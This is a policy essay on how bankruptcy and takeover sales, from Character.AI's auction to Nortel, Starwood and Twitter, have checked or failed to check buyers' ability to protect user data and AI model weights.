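The ombudsman's office dates back to the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' data, and in 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued to stop it from selling the data. According to Rijo's *Explaining notice of interest* (2026), the settlement allowed a sale only to a "qualified buyer" in the same line of business that would honour the old privacy policy. The same conditions later applied when the retailers RadioShack, Borders and Golfsmith sold customer data. Regulators in these cases examined buyers mainly for what they would do with the data.

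In 2005, Congress added a rule to the Bankruptcy Code for companies that have told consumers they will not transfer personal information to outsiders. Such a company can sell the information only if the sale is consistent with that policy, or if the judge approves it after a hearing with an ombudsman's advice. The judge must also consider whether the sale would break other laws.

The ombudsman can advise on the company's privacy policy, on what consumers would gain or lose from the sale, and on ways to reduce the harm. A good ombudsman might well ask how the buyer will keep hackers out, since a breach would compromise consumers' privacy, but the law does not require it. The law covers personal information such as names, email addresses, card numbers and other identifying details, but not model weights as such.

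The US Trustee wanted a privacy ombudsman for the sale, although it was unclear whether Character.AI needed one. The company's privacy policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the Trustee found the policy "ambiguous" and thought it suggested that the company could sell at least some chats, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). The Trustee also asked the company to document earlier versions of the policy and how it had told users about changes.

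The court ordered the appointment, and on 18 November the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson. Her task is unusually broad. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), citing North Carolina's attorney general, reports that it covers any sale of user accounts, chats, sensitive personal information, or "AI-related assets and platform operations". That would include the model weights. But her job is to advise the judge on consumer privacy, and the judge can reject her advice.

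### The objections of the attorneys general

The states moved quickly. On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they would expect of any buyer. Bot Mutiny lists these measures among the nine that they wanted:

- age checks that don't depend only on the birth date a user enters;
- limits on minors' open-ended chats;
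- removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- safeguards for users in a crisis;
- a privacy programme;
- advertising opt-outs that work on all of a user's devices;
- no training of models on chats beyond what users or parents agreed to;
- a chance for every user to delete their data before the sale;
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

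They also objected to the auction rules, arguing that the company's request had not made it "readily apparent" that the whole platform might be for sale (Rijo, 2026, *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*). At a hearing on 30 October, the judge indicated that he would overrule the objections to the rules. The standard contract the company published a week later contained none of the nine conditions.

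By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, and they asked the court to reject Smirks and Pangs. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), they objected that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data or move it to an affiliate without informing the judge, the states or the users. They also complained that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court had not seen.

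Several of the states' objections concerned the buyer. The contract named no parent company and allowed foreign investors, whose names only Character.AI would learn. It required the buyer to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer. The states seem to have raised this because the company had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder. The requirement also matters for security, because it does not cover the engineers who know how the company protects its systems.

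In its announcement of the auction result, Character.AI replied that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep running the service, and that the chats had to move with the platform so that users could still read them. It also said the buyer was committed to maintaining high standards of safety and privacy. Earlier in the case, the company had reminded users that they could delete their accounts and told them that its "data privacy and security practices are unchanged".

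This answers part of the complaint. A chatbot service would be worth much less without its users' accounts, and most users would probably be unhappy to lose their characters. The states have also won one of their main demands, the exclusion of children's accounts. But the buyer made its commitment in a press release, and the contract it signed in November did not include it. The states' worry about resale also remains, since even a buyer that intends to run the service today may sell it in two years.

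### What anyone asked about the buyer's security

Almost all of these questions were about who the buyer was or what it would choose to do. The table lists the published requests about user data separately from those about models.

| Who | User data | Models and weights |
|---|---|---|
| US Trustee | What the company may sell, and on what terms | No separate request in published accounts |
| States, October | A privacy programme, consent, deletion and advertising opt-outs | No training on chats beyond what users agreed to |
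| States, November | No sale of children's or other sensitive data; protections for users in any sale | No sale of models trained on that data |
| Ombudsman | Effects of the sale on consumers' privacy | The same, since her task includes AI-related assets |

The privacy programme is the closest thing to a security requirement for user data. Such a programme would normally include some protection against hackers, but Rijo's summary describes it in terms of consent before a company processes sensitive data and does not mention encryption, security staff or audits. The November objections, as Illinois summarises them, concern misuse and resale. A buyer could comply with every limit on how it uses the chats and still have them stolen by criminals.

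The states asked about the models for a different reason. They wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have used. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), an opinion piece, they asked the judge to exclude from the sale any models trained on sensitive data. They cited cases in which the FTC had ordered companies to destroy models after using personal data improperly. In 2022, for example, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with data from children under 13. If the judge agreed, the buyer would not receive those models and so could not leak them, but the bankrupt company would still hold them until somebody deleted them.

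The two concerns are linked. Jones points out that a model may retain personal information from its training data, which people can sometimes extract. Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations, so stolen weights might reveal parts of real chats. That gives the ombudsman a good reason to ask how the buyer will protect the weights, even though her task is privacy. The same reason would not apply to a model trained only on public text, even if that model would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

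The objectors pressed for the name of the bidder's backer, and the Trustee and the ombudsman dropped their objections to the bidder once they had it. Much like CFIUS, they wanted to know who was behind the purchase. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs belongs entirely to a venture fund, Octave Fund I. Knowing the backer's name lets people look for conflicts of interest and unwelcome investors, but it is little help in judging whether the fund can run a secure chatbot company. Published accounts of the filings mention no question about the buyer's security budget, who would run its security team or where it would keep the weights. The filings run to hundreds of pages and the final hearing is still ahead, so somebody may have asked or may yet ask.

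### How much a leak of the weights would matter

The sale includes all of Character.AI's models, but the company probably did not build all of them from scratch. It trained its own language models in its early years. In August 2024, when its founders returned to Google, it gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its existing technology and announced that it would make greater use of other developers' models alongside its own. "All AI models and weights" in the list of assets could therefore cover both older models that the company trained from scratch and newer ones that it adapted from free models.

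Anyone can download the original versions of Character.AI's adapted models for free, so a thief who stole the adapted versions would gain only the extra training that makes the characters more convincing, and perhaps traces of users' chats. The company's older models would be harder to get elsewhere, but a model that was good at conversation in 2024 is far behind what anyone can download at the end of 2026.

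The price also suggests that the weights were not close to the frontier. The winning bid covered the models, the app, the brand and millions of accounts, yet it was less than a third of the reported cost of training GPT-4 several years earlier. The lawsuits surely lowered the price, so it is not an exact measure of the technology's value. Still, the company would hardly have struggled to find one usable offer if bidders had thought the weights were close to the frontier.

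A rival state would therefore gain little from these weights. But criminals could use the chats for blackmail, and an intelligence service might search them for officials, soldiers or their relatives. Unlike a stolen password, a leaked conversation about suicidal thoughts cannot be changed. A buyer would need roughly SL3 on RAND's scale to have a good chance of keeping organised criminals from getting the chats. The attorneys general were probably right to focus mostly on the user data.

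### Whether anyone had to check

No public evidence shows that Smirks and Pangs is careless. It plans to run the service, so it may well leave the files on their current servers and keep some of the people who manage them. It has a commercial reason to protect the files, because a leak of intimate chats could drive users away and destroy an investment of more than $24 million. Octave Advisors may have excellent security advisers. The court may also learn more at the hearing than the public knows now.

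The new owner will still be subject to state privacy laws and FTC enforcement, and several states require companies to protect personal data with reasonable security. Regulators can punish the buyer after a breach, which gives it a reason to be careful from the start. But these laws protect personal data, so if thieves stole model weights that contained none, the buyer would lose a trade secret and regulators might have no grounds to penalize it.

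A compulsory security check would have had drawbacks as well. Every extra condition makes a bankrupt company harder to sell, and Character.AI had nearly run out of willing buyers before it filed. A lower price leaves less money for creditors, who can include people with claims against the company. Bankruptcy judges are also poorly equipped to assess computer security in a few weeks. A thorough review of the weights would probably not have been worth the delay for models as ordinary as these.

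The procedure would be the same, though, if the weights were much more valuable. Suppose a company with an unpublished frontier model went bankrupt, which is far less likely. It could sell the weights to an American buyer after a few weeks of bidding, and the judge would apply the same tests of price, notice, good faith and ability to perform contracts. If the model held no personal information, there might be no ombudsman, and the attorneys general would have much less reason to appear, with no private chats to protect. A federal department could ask the judge to consider the buyer's security, but it would have to notice the sale in time and decide to take part.

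The Character.AI case suggests a practical way to check a buyer's security. The court found an independent expert within weeks, gave her a task that included the AI models, and let the auction go ahead. A bankruptcy court could appoint a security expert in the same way when a frontier model is for sale. The expert could ask where the buyer will keep the weights, who will guard them and who else has a copy, and the judge could make the answers part of the sale order. Congress would not need to set up a new agency for this, but it would probably have to change the Bankruptcy Code to require the check in every such sale.

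## Earlier distressed sales: Nortel, Molycorp and FTX's shares in Anthropic

Character.AI's weights were probably too ordinary for a rival state to want, and no frontier developer has gone through bankruptcy yet. Earlier sales give some idea of what could happen if one did. Nortel, a telecommunications company, sold its business in pieces after hackers had spent years in its network. When the mining company Molycorp went bankrupt, a Chinese company gained a share in the only rare-earth mine in the United States. FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold a large block of shares in Anthropic, which was financially healthy.

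### Intruders in Nortel's network

Nortel made telephone and internet equipment in Canada. At its peak it was the ninth most valuable company in the world, according to the University of Ottawa's *Key lessons learned from the demise of Nortel* (2014). It filed for bankruptcy in January 2009 and sold its main units to Avaya, Ciena, Ericsson and Genband. In February 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had been in Nortel's network for nearly ten years. The newspaper's main source was Brian Shields, who had led the company's investigation, but its reporters had also read an internal Nortel report.

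The best-documented events date from 2004. According to Rashid's summary of the Journal's account, *Cyber-Spies Intercepted Sensitive Files, Emails From Nortel* (2012), an employee noticed that a senior executive had downloaded an unusual set of documents, but the executive denied doing so. Investigators found that someone with internet addresses in China was using passwords stolen from seven executives. Shields told management that the intruders had taken at least 1,488 documents. They downloaded 779 of these through the chief executive's account in seven hours one Saturday, according to Global News' *Inside the Chinese military attack on Nortel* (2020).

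Nortel changed the seven passwords but, according to its own internal report, otherwise did "nothing from a security standpoint". Six months later, Shields saw computers still sending data to Shanghai, but the company rejected his proposals for stronger protection. The day after he left in early 2009, he learned that two computers had rootkits, software that hides an intruder's programs from ordinary checks. The Financial Post's *Nortel hacked to pieces* (2012) cites an outside expert who had examined some of the machines and said that one rootkit survived even after Shields wiped the hard drive. The expert spoke anonymously and had hoped to get paid work from Nortel.

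Other parts of the story are less certain. The claim that the hackers arrived as early as 2000 comes from Shields. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Nortel* lists China as the suspected sponsor. The Chinese embassy denied involvement, and a security consultant quoted by Rashid pointed out that a hacker anywhere could have worked through a hijacked computer in Shanghai. Shields also believes that espionage brought Nortel down, but the University of Ottawa's researchers found no evidence of this and blamed outside shocks and bad management.

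Shields said Nortel did not tell prospective buyers about the hack, according to CRN's *Chinese Hackers Reportedly Snooped On Nortel For Years*. Statements from two of the buyers largely support his account. Ciena said nobody had told it during the sale. Avaya said it found out after its purchase, looked into the matter and "disposed of it to our satisfaction", according to SiliconANGLE's *Nortel Hacked For 10 Years, Failed To Inform Buyers* (2012).

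Nortel employees may then have connected infected computers to the buyers' networks. Former Nortel IT staff told the Journal that many employees kept their old computers when they moved to Avaya and Genband, and connected them to their new employers' systems. Matsumoto writes in *Nortel Got Super-Hacked* that Nortel's former chief executive, Mike Zafirovski, thought it unlikely that the buyers had inherited the problem. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the connected computers was infected.

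The sale gave managers a reason not to investigate. Shields told the Financial Post that in late 2008 he wanted to examine Zafirovski's computer, but his manager refused because the chief executive was busy selling business units. The manager declined to comment. The outside expert thought some buyers would have paid less if they had known about the infection. But financial distress explains only part of Nortel's neglect, which began in 2004, long before it was selling its units.

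In Nortel's case, the weakness began with the seller. A review of Avaya's own security would not have found the rootkits unless someone inspected the machines Avaya was acquiring. The buyer's competence mattered afterwards, because a careful buyer would move the files it needed onto clean computers and scrap the old ones. Not every buyer could have managed that. Shields says that after the Journal's story appeared, an employee of one buyer asked him for help, and that this employee was the only person there handling computer security, on top of other duties.

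The buyer of a bankrupt AI company would need to take similar precautions and also check the model files, because some file formats can run hidden code when loaded. Even a competent buyer could do nothing about copies of the weights that intruders had taken before the sale.

### What Canada asked Nortel's buyers

All four buyers were foreign, three American and one Swedish, so the Canadian government could intervene under the Investment Canada Act. The Act required a review of large foreign takeovers for their "net benefit" to the country, and a March 2009 amendment had added a power to review investments on national security grounds.

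Ericsson of Sweden did not need a net-benefit review. Industry Canada (2009) found that the assets fell below the threshold of 312 million Canadian dollars, although Ericsson was paying 1.13 billion US dollars for them. Tony Clement, the industry minister, also saw no grounds to believe that the sale could harm national security. Research In Motion, the Canadian maker of BlackBerry phones, had lobbied him to block the sale. It argued that keeping Nortel's technology in Canada was vital to national security, according to International Business Times' *Canada considers review of Ericsson-Nortel deal*.

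Industry Canada announced in December 2009 that Clement had approved Avaya's purchase after the company promised to keep Nortel's research centres in Belleville and Ottawa and to employ many of their staff. Ciena made similar promises about research, according to Channel Daily News. None of these public statements mentioned the security of Nortel's network or the buyers' ability to clean it. The act keeps such discussions confidential, so officials may have raised the issue privately. But if Nortel told them as little as it told Ciena, they had no particular reason to ask.

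### Molycorp's mine and the case against bankruptcy courts

Molycorp owned Mountain Pass in California, the only US mine for rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. The company filed for bankruptcy in June 2015, and two years later a group called MP Mine Operations bought the mine for $20.5 million. Two American investment firms controlled the group. Shenghe Resources, a partly state-owned Chinese company, held a non-voting stake of just under 10 per cent and sold the mine's output in China, where most of the world's rare earths are refined.

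CFIUS probably could not have reviewed Shenghe's stake, because FIRRMA had not yet extended reviews beyond deals that gave a foreign buyer control. Even under FIRRMA, a stake that passive might escape review.

Stewart (2020), a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, uses Molycorp in *Full Court Press* as an example of how rival states can acquire sensitive technology through US bankruptcy courts. She overstates Shenghe's position by saying that it acquired the mining rights, but her wider argument doesn't depend on this case.

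Bankruptcy exposes information even if no foreign company wins the auction. A bankrupt company must file lists of its assets and contracts, and creditors can question its managers. Potential buyers may inspect trade secrets and technical plans before they bid. A judge can seal documents or hear evidence in private, but usually someone has to point out the danger first.

Few people in a bankruptcy court have a reason to ask for a CFIUS review. The company and the buyer want to close the sale, and the creditors want to be paid quickly. A losing American bidder might welcome a review but would probably lack the legal standing to ask for one. In 2017, when the chip-design company ATopTech went bankrupt, its creditor and competitor Synopsys sought information about a buyer whose main shareholder was a Hong Kong company. The buyer persuaded the judge to block the requests, and the sale went ahead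 without a CFIUS review.

Stewart's own cases suggest that the loophole is narrower than she fears. She notes in a footnote that CFIUS eventually reviewed and approved the ATopTech sale. In an earlier case, a Hong Kong company withdrew from a joint bid for the bankrupt telecommunications company Global Crossing because it expected trouble with CFIUS. CFIUS also helped settle the terms on which a Chinese-owned company bought much of Takata, the bankrupt airbag maker. CFIUS now looks for unreported deals more actively than it did when Stewart wrote. Her stronger argument is that a review after the sale may come too late to stop the new owner from copying what it bought.

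A model also differs from a mine in that it can be copied. Mountain Pass stayed in California regardless of who held the shares. In 2025 its operator stopped sending ore concentrate to China, and the US Defense Department agreed to become the operator's largest shareholder. The government could not usefully buy back model weights once a rival state had a copy.

### Fitting a CFIUS review into a court's timetable

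FIRRMA required CFIUS to clarify in its regulations that its powers cover deals that arise "pursuant to a bankruptcy proceeding or other form of default on debt". This mostly confirmed existing practice, as CFIUS had reviewed bankruptcy sales for years. The usual limits on CFIUS's jurisdiction still apply, and a judge's approval of a sale does not replace CFIUS clearance.

Character.AI planned to finish its sale in 80 days, but a full CFIUS review can take 105, plus the weeks lawyers spend preparing the notice. The seller has to pay staff and computing bills throughout. If filing is compulsory, the parties must file at least 30 days before closing, which leaves little time in a fast auction.

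Lawyers have several ways to fit CFIUS review into a bankruptcy sale. A foreign bidder can file early, while the auction is still under way. The judge can approve the sale first, with a contract that delays closing until CFIUS clears it. The seller can ask for a deposit that the bidder loses if clearance fails, and can keep a backup bidder. If the deal seems harmless, the parties can try filing a short declaration instead of a full notice.

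Even a sensitive sale can pass review fairly quickly, as happened with A123 Systems, an American battery maker with government funding. Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, first agreed to pay $465 million for 80 per cent of the company but withdrew after members of Congress objected. A123 then went bankrupt, and Wanxiang outbid an American company at the auction in December 2012. CFIUS approved the purchase about seven weeks later. An American company, Navitas, bought A123's military business separately. According to Stewart, experts suspected that Wanxiang expected an easier review in bankruptcy. The separate sale of the military business, the most sensitive part, is at least as likely to explain the quick approval.

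Dividing up a bankrupt frontier developer would be harder, because the same weights may serve both its military and its commercial customers. American bidders would also be more attractive, even if they offered a lower price, because they do not have to wait for CFIUS. Screening foreign buyers could therefore steer a distressed company towards a domestic buyer whose security nobody has checked.

### FTX's shares in Anthropic

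FTX bought about 8 per cent of Anthropic for $500 million in 2021, according to Unchained. FTX collapsed in November 2022. In March 2024 the people running its bankruptcy agreed to sell roughly two-thirds of the holding, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million. They sold the rest later that year.

The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, which bought 16.6 million shares for $500 million, according to court documents cited in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. That was more than half of the shares on sale and about 3 per cent of Anthropic. ATIC is linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. Jane Street, a trading firm, paid about $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity paid more than $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. All three paid about $30 a share.

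Saudi investors were not among the buyers. According to The Block, CNBC cited anonymous sources as saying that Anthropic had ruled them out on national security grounds. Anthropic's founders could reject investors, although they were not involved in the fundraising, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. They evidently did not object to Abu Dhabi. Anthropic thus screened buyers by nationality in a sale that CFIUS might have had no power to review.

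The weights stayed with Anthropic and its staff, as in any share sale. The shares reportedly carried no votes, so the buyers could not have changed Anthropic's security budget or ordered anyone to hand over files. Even very poor computer security at Jane Street, one of the buyers, would not have made the weights easier to steal. Critics of investment screening would be wrong to count every distressed sale of AI assets as a danger, because many will involve small blocks of shares like these.

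Anthropic could turn investors away because it was solvent and only its shareholder FTX was bankrupt. If Anthropic itself had been bankrupt, its founders would have had much less say over who bought it.

### If a lender seized the weights

A lender can have a claim on a model's weights even if the loan contract never mentions them. If the company has pledged everything it owns, the public notice that protects the lender's claim can simply say "all assets" in most US states. Weights would usually count as general intangibles, a category that also covers trade secrets and software.

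A lender that forecloses without going to court must do so peacefully. This is easy with a delivery van, but taking files on a protected server requires passwords and decryption keys, so the lender has to rely on the borrower's staff or get a court order. If the borrower files for bankruptcy first, the lender must stop. It can ask the judge for permission to continue, or it can bid at the auction using the debt it is owed instead of cash. A credit fund could acquire the model's weights that way without having planned to own an AI company.

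The outcome would be very different from FTX's sale because the lender would hold the files, or at least the keys to them, and the engineers who had protected them would not have to work for the lender. Anthropic's right to reject shareholders would not apply to a lender selling files. Bidders would also want to examine the model before paying, which adds to the risk unless the lender keeps the files to itself and lets bidders test the model through a controlled service.

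The law on secured loans gives some protection, though mainly to the borrower and other creditors. The sale must be "commercially reasonable", which is mainly a test of price and procedure. A lender must also take reasonable care of collateral in its possession, but that rule was written for physical goods, and it is unclear how far it applies to files. CFIUS normally ignores a foreign lender's loan until a default seems close and the lender might gain control.

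Weights are poor collateral in some ways, which should limit the problem. They age quickly, a leak can make them almost worthless, and their legal status is uncertain. *The New Distressed Asset*, a guide by the law firm Spencer Fane, warns that owners of licensed training data may try to end their licences when an AI company fails, and that courts have not decided whether anyone may then keep using the model. Lenders have reason to prefer chips, which they can resell. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 against its Nvidia chips. But a lender that repossesses servers may also receive any data left on their drives, as Nortel's buyers may have done.

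According to the same guide, a trained model may be the most valuable thing a bankrupt AI company owns. Its checklist for buyers covers privacy, confidential legal advice, other companies' trade secrets and transfers of European data, but not how the buyer will protect the model. The guide also describes specialised funds that look for failed companies' internal chats, emails and code records to use as training data. In a frontier developer's case, those archives could contain much of the know-how that RAND distinguishes from the weights, so selling them might reveal more of the company's methods than selling its latest model.

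### Whether a frontier developer could reach a fire sale

The leading developers have enormous bills. Fortune reported in November, from Anthropic's securities filing, that the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit in the second. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. The filing also listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mainly for computing and infrastructure.

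Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, so the operating loss was only about 3 per cent of sales. In May investors had put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (2026). A company in that position can normally raise more money long before it has to sell its models.

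Anthropic's weak point is its commitments, which equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It has to keep growing to meet them, unless it can renegotiate them or spread them over a very long time. Quarter-on-quarter growth had already slowed from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent. That is still very fast, but a company that signs contracts on the assumption of rapid growth can get into trouble while its sales are still rising.

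If investors lost confidence in AI generally, a developer could also need help just when its usual backers were short of money themselves. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. It is circular partly because chip makers and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then spend much of the money on those investors' products. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

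Even then, a rescue looks more likely than an auction. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Each would lose an investment and a major customer if its partner failed. All three run large security teams, and they already host the models, so a takeover might not require moving the weights. Competition authorities could object, but they tend to be more lenient when the company would otherwise collapse.

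However, large companies can also have poor security. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, and a federal review board later called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. A large company may also rescue only the parts it wants, much as Google did with Character.AI in 2024. The rest of Character.AI went bankrupt two years later.

A smaller developer is more likely to end up in a fire sale because it has fewer rich backers. Its best model may be only months behind the leaders', which is close enough for the weights to be worth stealing. If an American company bought it, with or without a bankruptcy, CFIUS could not review the purchase.

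## Domestic takeovers and security: Starwood and Twitter

The hotel company Marriott bought its rival Starwood in 2016, and Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Both buyers were American, and neither had to show beforehand that they could keep the acquired company's data safe. Neither deal was about model weights, but Twitter, since renamed X, now belongs to the same group as the frontier model developer xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX bought in 2026.

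### The intruders in Starwood's network

Hackers broke into Starwood's systems in 2014. Marriott completed its purchase of Starwood in September 2016, for about $13 billion, but did not discover the intrusion until September 2018, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty notice* (2020). The hackers were therefore in the network for about four years, roughly half of that time under Marriott's ownership. The attack exposed data on about 339 million customers, including contact details, travel dates and unencrypted passport numbers.

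Marriott had some warning. In November 2015, four days after Marriott announced the deal, Starwood told customers about a smaller breach involving payment cards. Neither company found the larger one in the ten months before the sale closed.

In March 2016 the Chinese insurer Anbang led an offer of about $14 billion for Starwood, competing with Marriott's. CFIUS would probably have examined the offer closely, but Anbang withdrew it within weeks. US officials later blamed China for the intrusion, which China denied. If the officials were right, Chinese hackers were already inside Starwood's network when Anbang made its bid, and blocking the bid would not have removed them.

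### What regulators said about Marriott's checks

Marriott made only limited checks of Starwood's data systems when it bought the company, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2020). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, did not rule on whether Marriott should have checked more thoroughly. Its penalty covered only the period from 25 May 2018, when Europe's current data protection rules took effect. The ICO also accepted that a buyer may be unable to inspect a competitor in depth during a takeover, as Doyle Clayton's *ICO fines Marriott £18.4million for a data breach* notes. Competition law limits what rivals can tell each other before a deal closes, and a seller may not want to show its systems to a bidder who could still withdraw.

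Marriott could not rely on that excuse once it owned the network. Clifford Chance's *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty* (2020) quotes the ICO's view that due diligence is "not time-limited or a 'one-off' requirement". The ICO criticised Marriott for not monitoring powerful user accounts and databases closely enough, leaving some passport numbers unencrypted, and failing to control which programs could run on critical servers. Marriott could have fixed all of these problems without knowing that hackers were present.

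The ICO proposed fining Marriott £99.2 million in 2019 but reduced the fine to £18.4 million in October 2020. According to Doyle Clayton, that was far less than 1 per cent of Marriott's worldwide turnover, and the maximum was 4 per cent.

US regulators took longer, with the FTC alleging in October 2024 that Marriott and Starwood had falsely claimed to have reasonable security and that their security failures led to at least three breaches affecting more than 344 million customers. One of these began in Marriott's own network in 2018, so the buyer had weaknesses too. The FTC's final order of 20 December 2024 (Liebermann, Pastore and colleagues, *FTC’s Consent Order Against Marriott*, 2025) requires a comprehensive security programme. Marriott also agreed to pay $52 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia (Perkins Coie, *FTC and State Coalition Settle Data Breach Cases with Marriott*).

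The states' settlement requires Marriott to assess the security of any company it buys and to plan how to fix any gaps as it connects the networks. An American buyer can therefore have a legal duty to check what it acquires. No official imposed this duty when Marriott bought Starwood in 2016. Marriott received it eight years later, and only because that purchase had gone badly.

### How joining two networks creates openings

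After a merger, managers usually want employees of each company to get quick access to the other's systems. Engineers may connect the two directories of user accounts so that each network accepts the other's logins. They open routes through firewalls, copy databases into new systems, and give broad access to the consultants helping with the work. An intruder in the less secure network can then steal an administrator's password and use it in the other.

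Neglect creates other openings. The buyer may not know about every server it has acquired, so nobody installs security updates on the forgotten ones. Accounts of former employees may stay active. The security team receives alerts from unfamiliar systems while the people who understood those systems look for new jobs.

Keeping the networks apart avoids many of these problems. Marriott kept Starwood's reservation system on a separate network and said the hackers had reached only that network. But Starwood's infected system stayed in use for two years while Marriott prepared to replace it.

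The buyer of an AI developer faces the same choice. If it leaves the weights on the developer's servers to keep them off its own network, it still has to search those servers for intruders.

### Musk's foreign investors

Musk, an American citizen, completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. The waiting period for a US competition review had expired in June without a challenge. Some of his fellow investors were foreign. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal of Saudi Arabia and his investment company kept shares worth about $1.9 billion, Qatar's state investment fund put in $375 million, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance put in $500 million.

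In November 2022 President Joe Biden said that Musk's relationships with other countries were worth looking at. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen first said she saw no basis for a review, then said she had misspoken and that it would be appropriate to look at any risks. CFIUS could have reviewed the foreign investors' stakes but not Musk's purchase, and no review of those stakes became public.

Officials had grounds for concern about Saudi access to Twitter's data. In August 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors also charged a colleague, who had fled to Saudi Arabia, with looking up the data of thousands of users. Both men had obtained the data through their jobs in 2014 and 2015, so limits on Saudi shareholders' rights would not have stopped them, though stricter controls on what employees could see might have.

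### The FTC order that survived the takeover

Twitter also had a legal duty to protect its users' data when Musk bought it. In 2011, after hackers got into Twitter's internal systems, the FTC ordered the company to run a security programme and have outside experts assess it every two years. In May 2022, about five months before Musk took over, Twitter paid a $150 million penalty for violating that order (Fortune, 2023). It had targeted advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that users had provided for account security. Twitter also accepted a stricter 20-year order, which lets FTC staff demand documents and sworn answers within 14 days.

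Within two weeks of the takeover, most of the executives responsible for compliance had left. The heads of information security and compliance resigned on 9 November and the chief privacy officer on 10 November, according to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026). Half of all employees left within weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). Ernst & Young, which Twitter had hired to assess its security and privacy, quit in February 2023. The government attributed the firm's decision to the departures at Twitter and a lack of support from the company.

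The government wrote that filing to stop X from escaping the order, so it stressed the bad news. X had complained that the FTC's investigation was biased and out of control. But even X's petition confirms the executives' departures.

Twitter's closest documented call came when Musk invited outside writers to examine its internal records. FTC chair Lina Khan told House Republicans in a February 2024 letter that Musk's instructions would have violated the order but that security employees prevented a violation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024). The writers worked with employees who used the systems for them and never got direct access themselves, the Sun Journal reported, citing the letter.

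In her letter, Khan credits "longtime information security employees" with adding the safeguards. The order presumably helped them resist a new owner, because they could point to a legal duty. But the order depended on experienced employees staying to apply it after many of their colleagues had left.

Later evidence favours X. According to X's petition, FTI Consulting, which the FTC approved as the new assessor, examined the company's programme for the two years from May 2023 and found no material violations of the order. X also says it has answered more than 200 demand letters from the FTC and given it more than 22,000 documents. X is quoting an assessment that helps its case, and the period begins seven months after the takeover, so the assessment is of little use for judging the chaotic first weeks. It is still good evidence that a company can lose much of its staff and afterwards run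 an acceptable security programme.

X has tried twice to end the order. In November 2023 a judge refused its first request because the court "lacks the power" to lift duties that the FTC imposed, according to Law360's case page, *United States of America v. Twitter, Inc* (2022). In May 2026 X petitioned the FTC itself, arguing that the company that broke the rules no longer exists, that other laws already require the same protections, and that the order takes engineers away from AI work. It said compliance had cost close to $17 million so far, about 0.04 per cent of what Musk paid for Twitter.

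MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that a coalition of 12 states backed the petition, while privacy groups and three Democratic senators opposed it. *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* (Budington, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that a company should not escape an order by changing its name.

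The order is a useful example for AI companies because it binds the company whoever owns it. A buyer of any nationality would have to keep the programme running and let outsiders assess it. But the FTC imposed it only after security failures, so a company with a clean record would have no such order. The order also protects users' data rather than the company's own secrets. In March 2023 Twitter asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove parts of Twitter's source code that somebody had posted there. Model weights are more like source code than like a list of email addresses, and the FTC order does little to protect source code.

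### From X to xAI and SpaceX

Musk merged X with his AI company, xAI, in March 2025. xAI paid for X in shares, and the deal valued X at $33 billion after debt and xAI at $80 billion. In February 2026 SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought xAI, including X.

Musk announced both deals as already complete, and neither announcement mentioned an outside security review. US merger law exempts many deals between companies that the same person controls, so competition officials may have had nothing to examine. CFIUS had no jurisdiction over either purchase. The SpaceX deal is a real example of what critics fear, because a frontier developer passed to a domestic buyer without any publicly known security check.

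However, the deal is a weak test of the risk from a careless buyer. Musk ran xAI before and after the sale, which did not by itself move any files. SpaceX launches military satellites and has long had to follow government rules on protecting classified work and rocket technology, so it may well guard the model weights better than xAI did.

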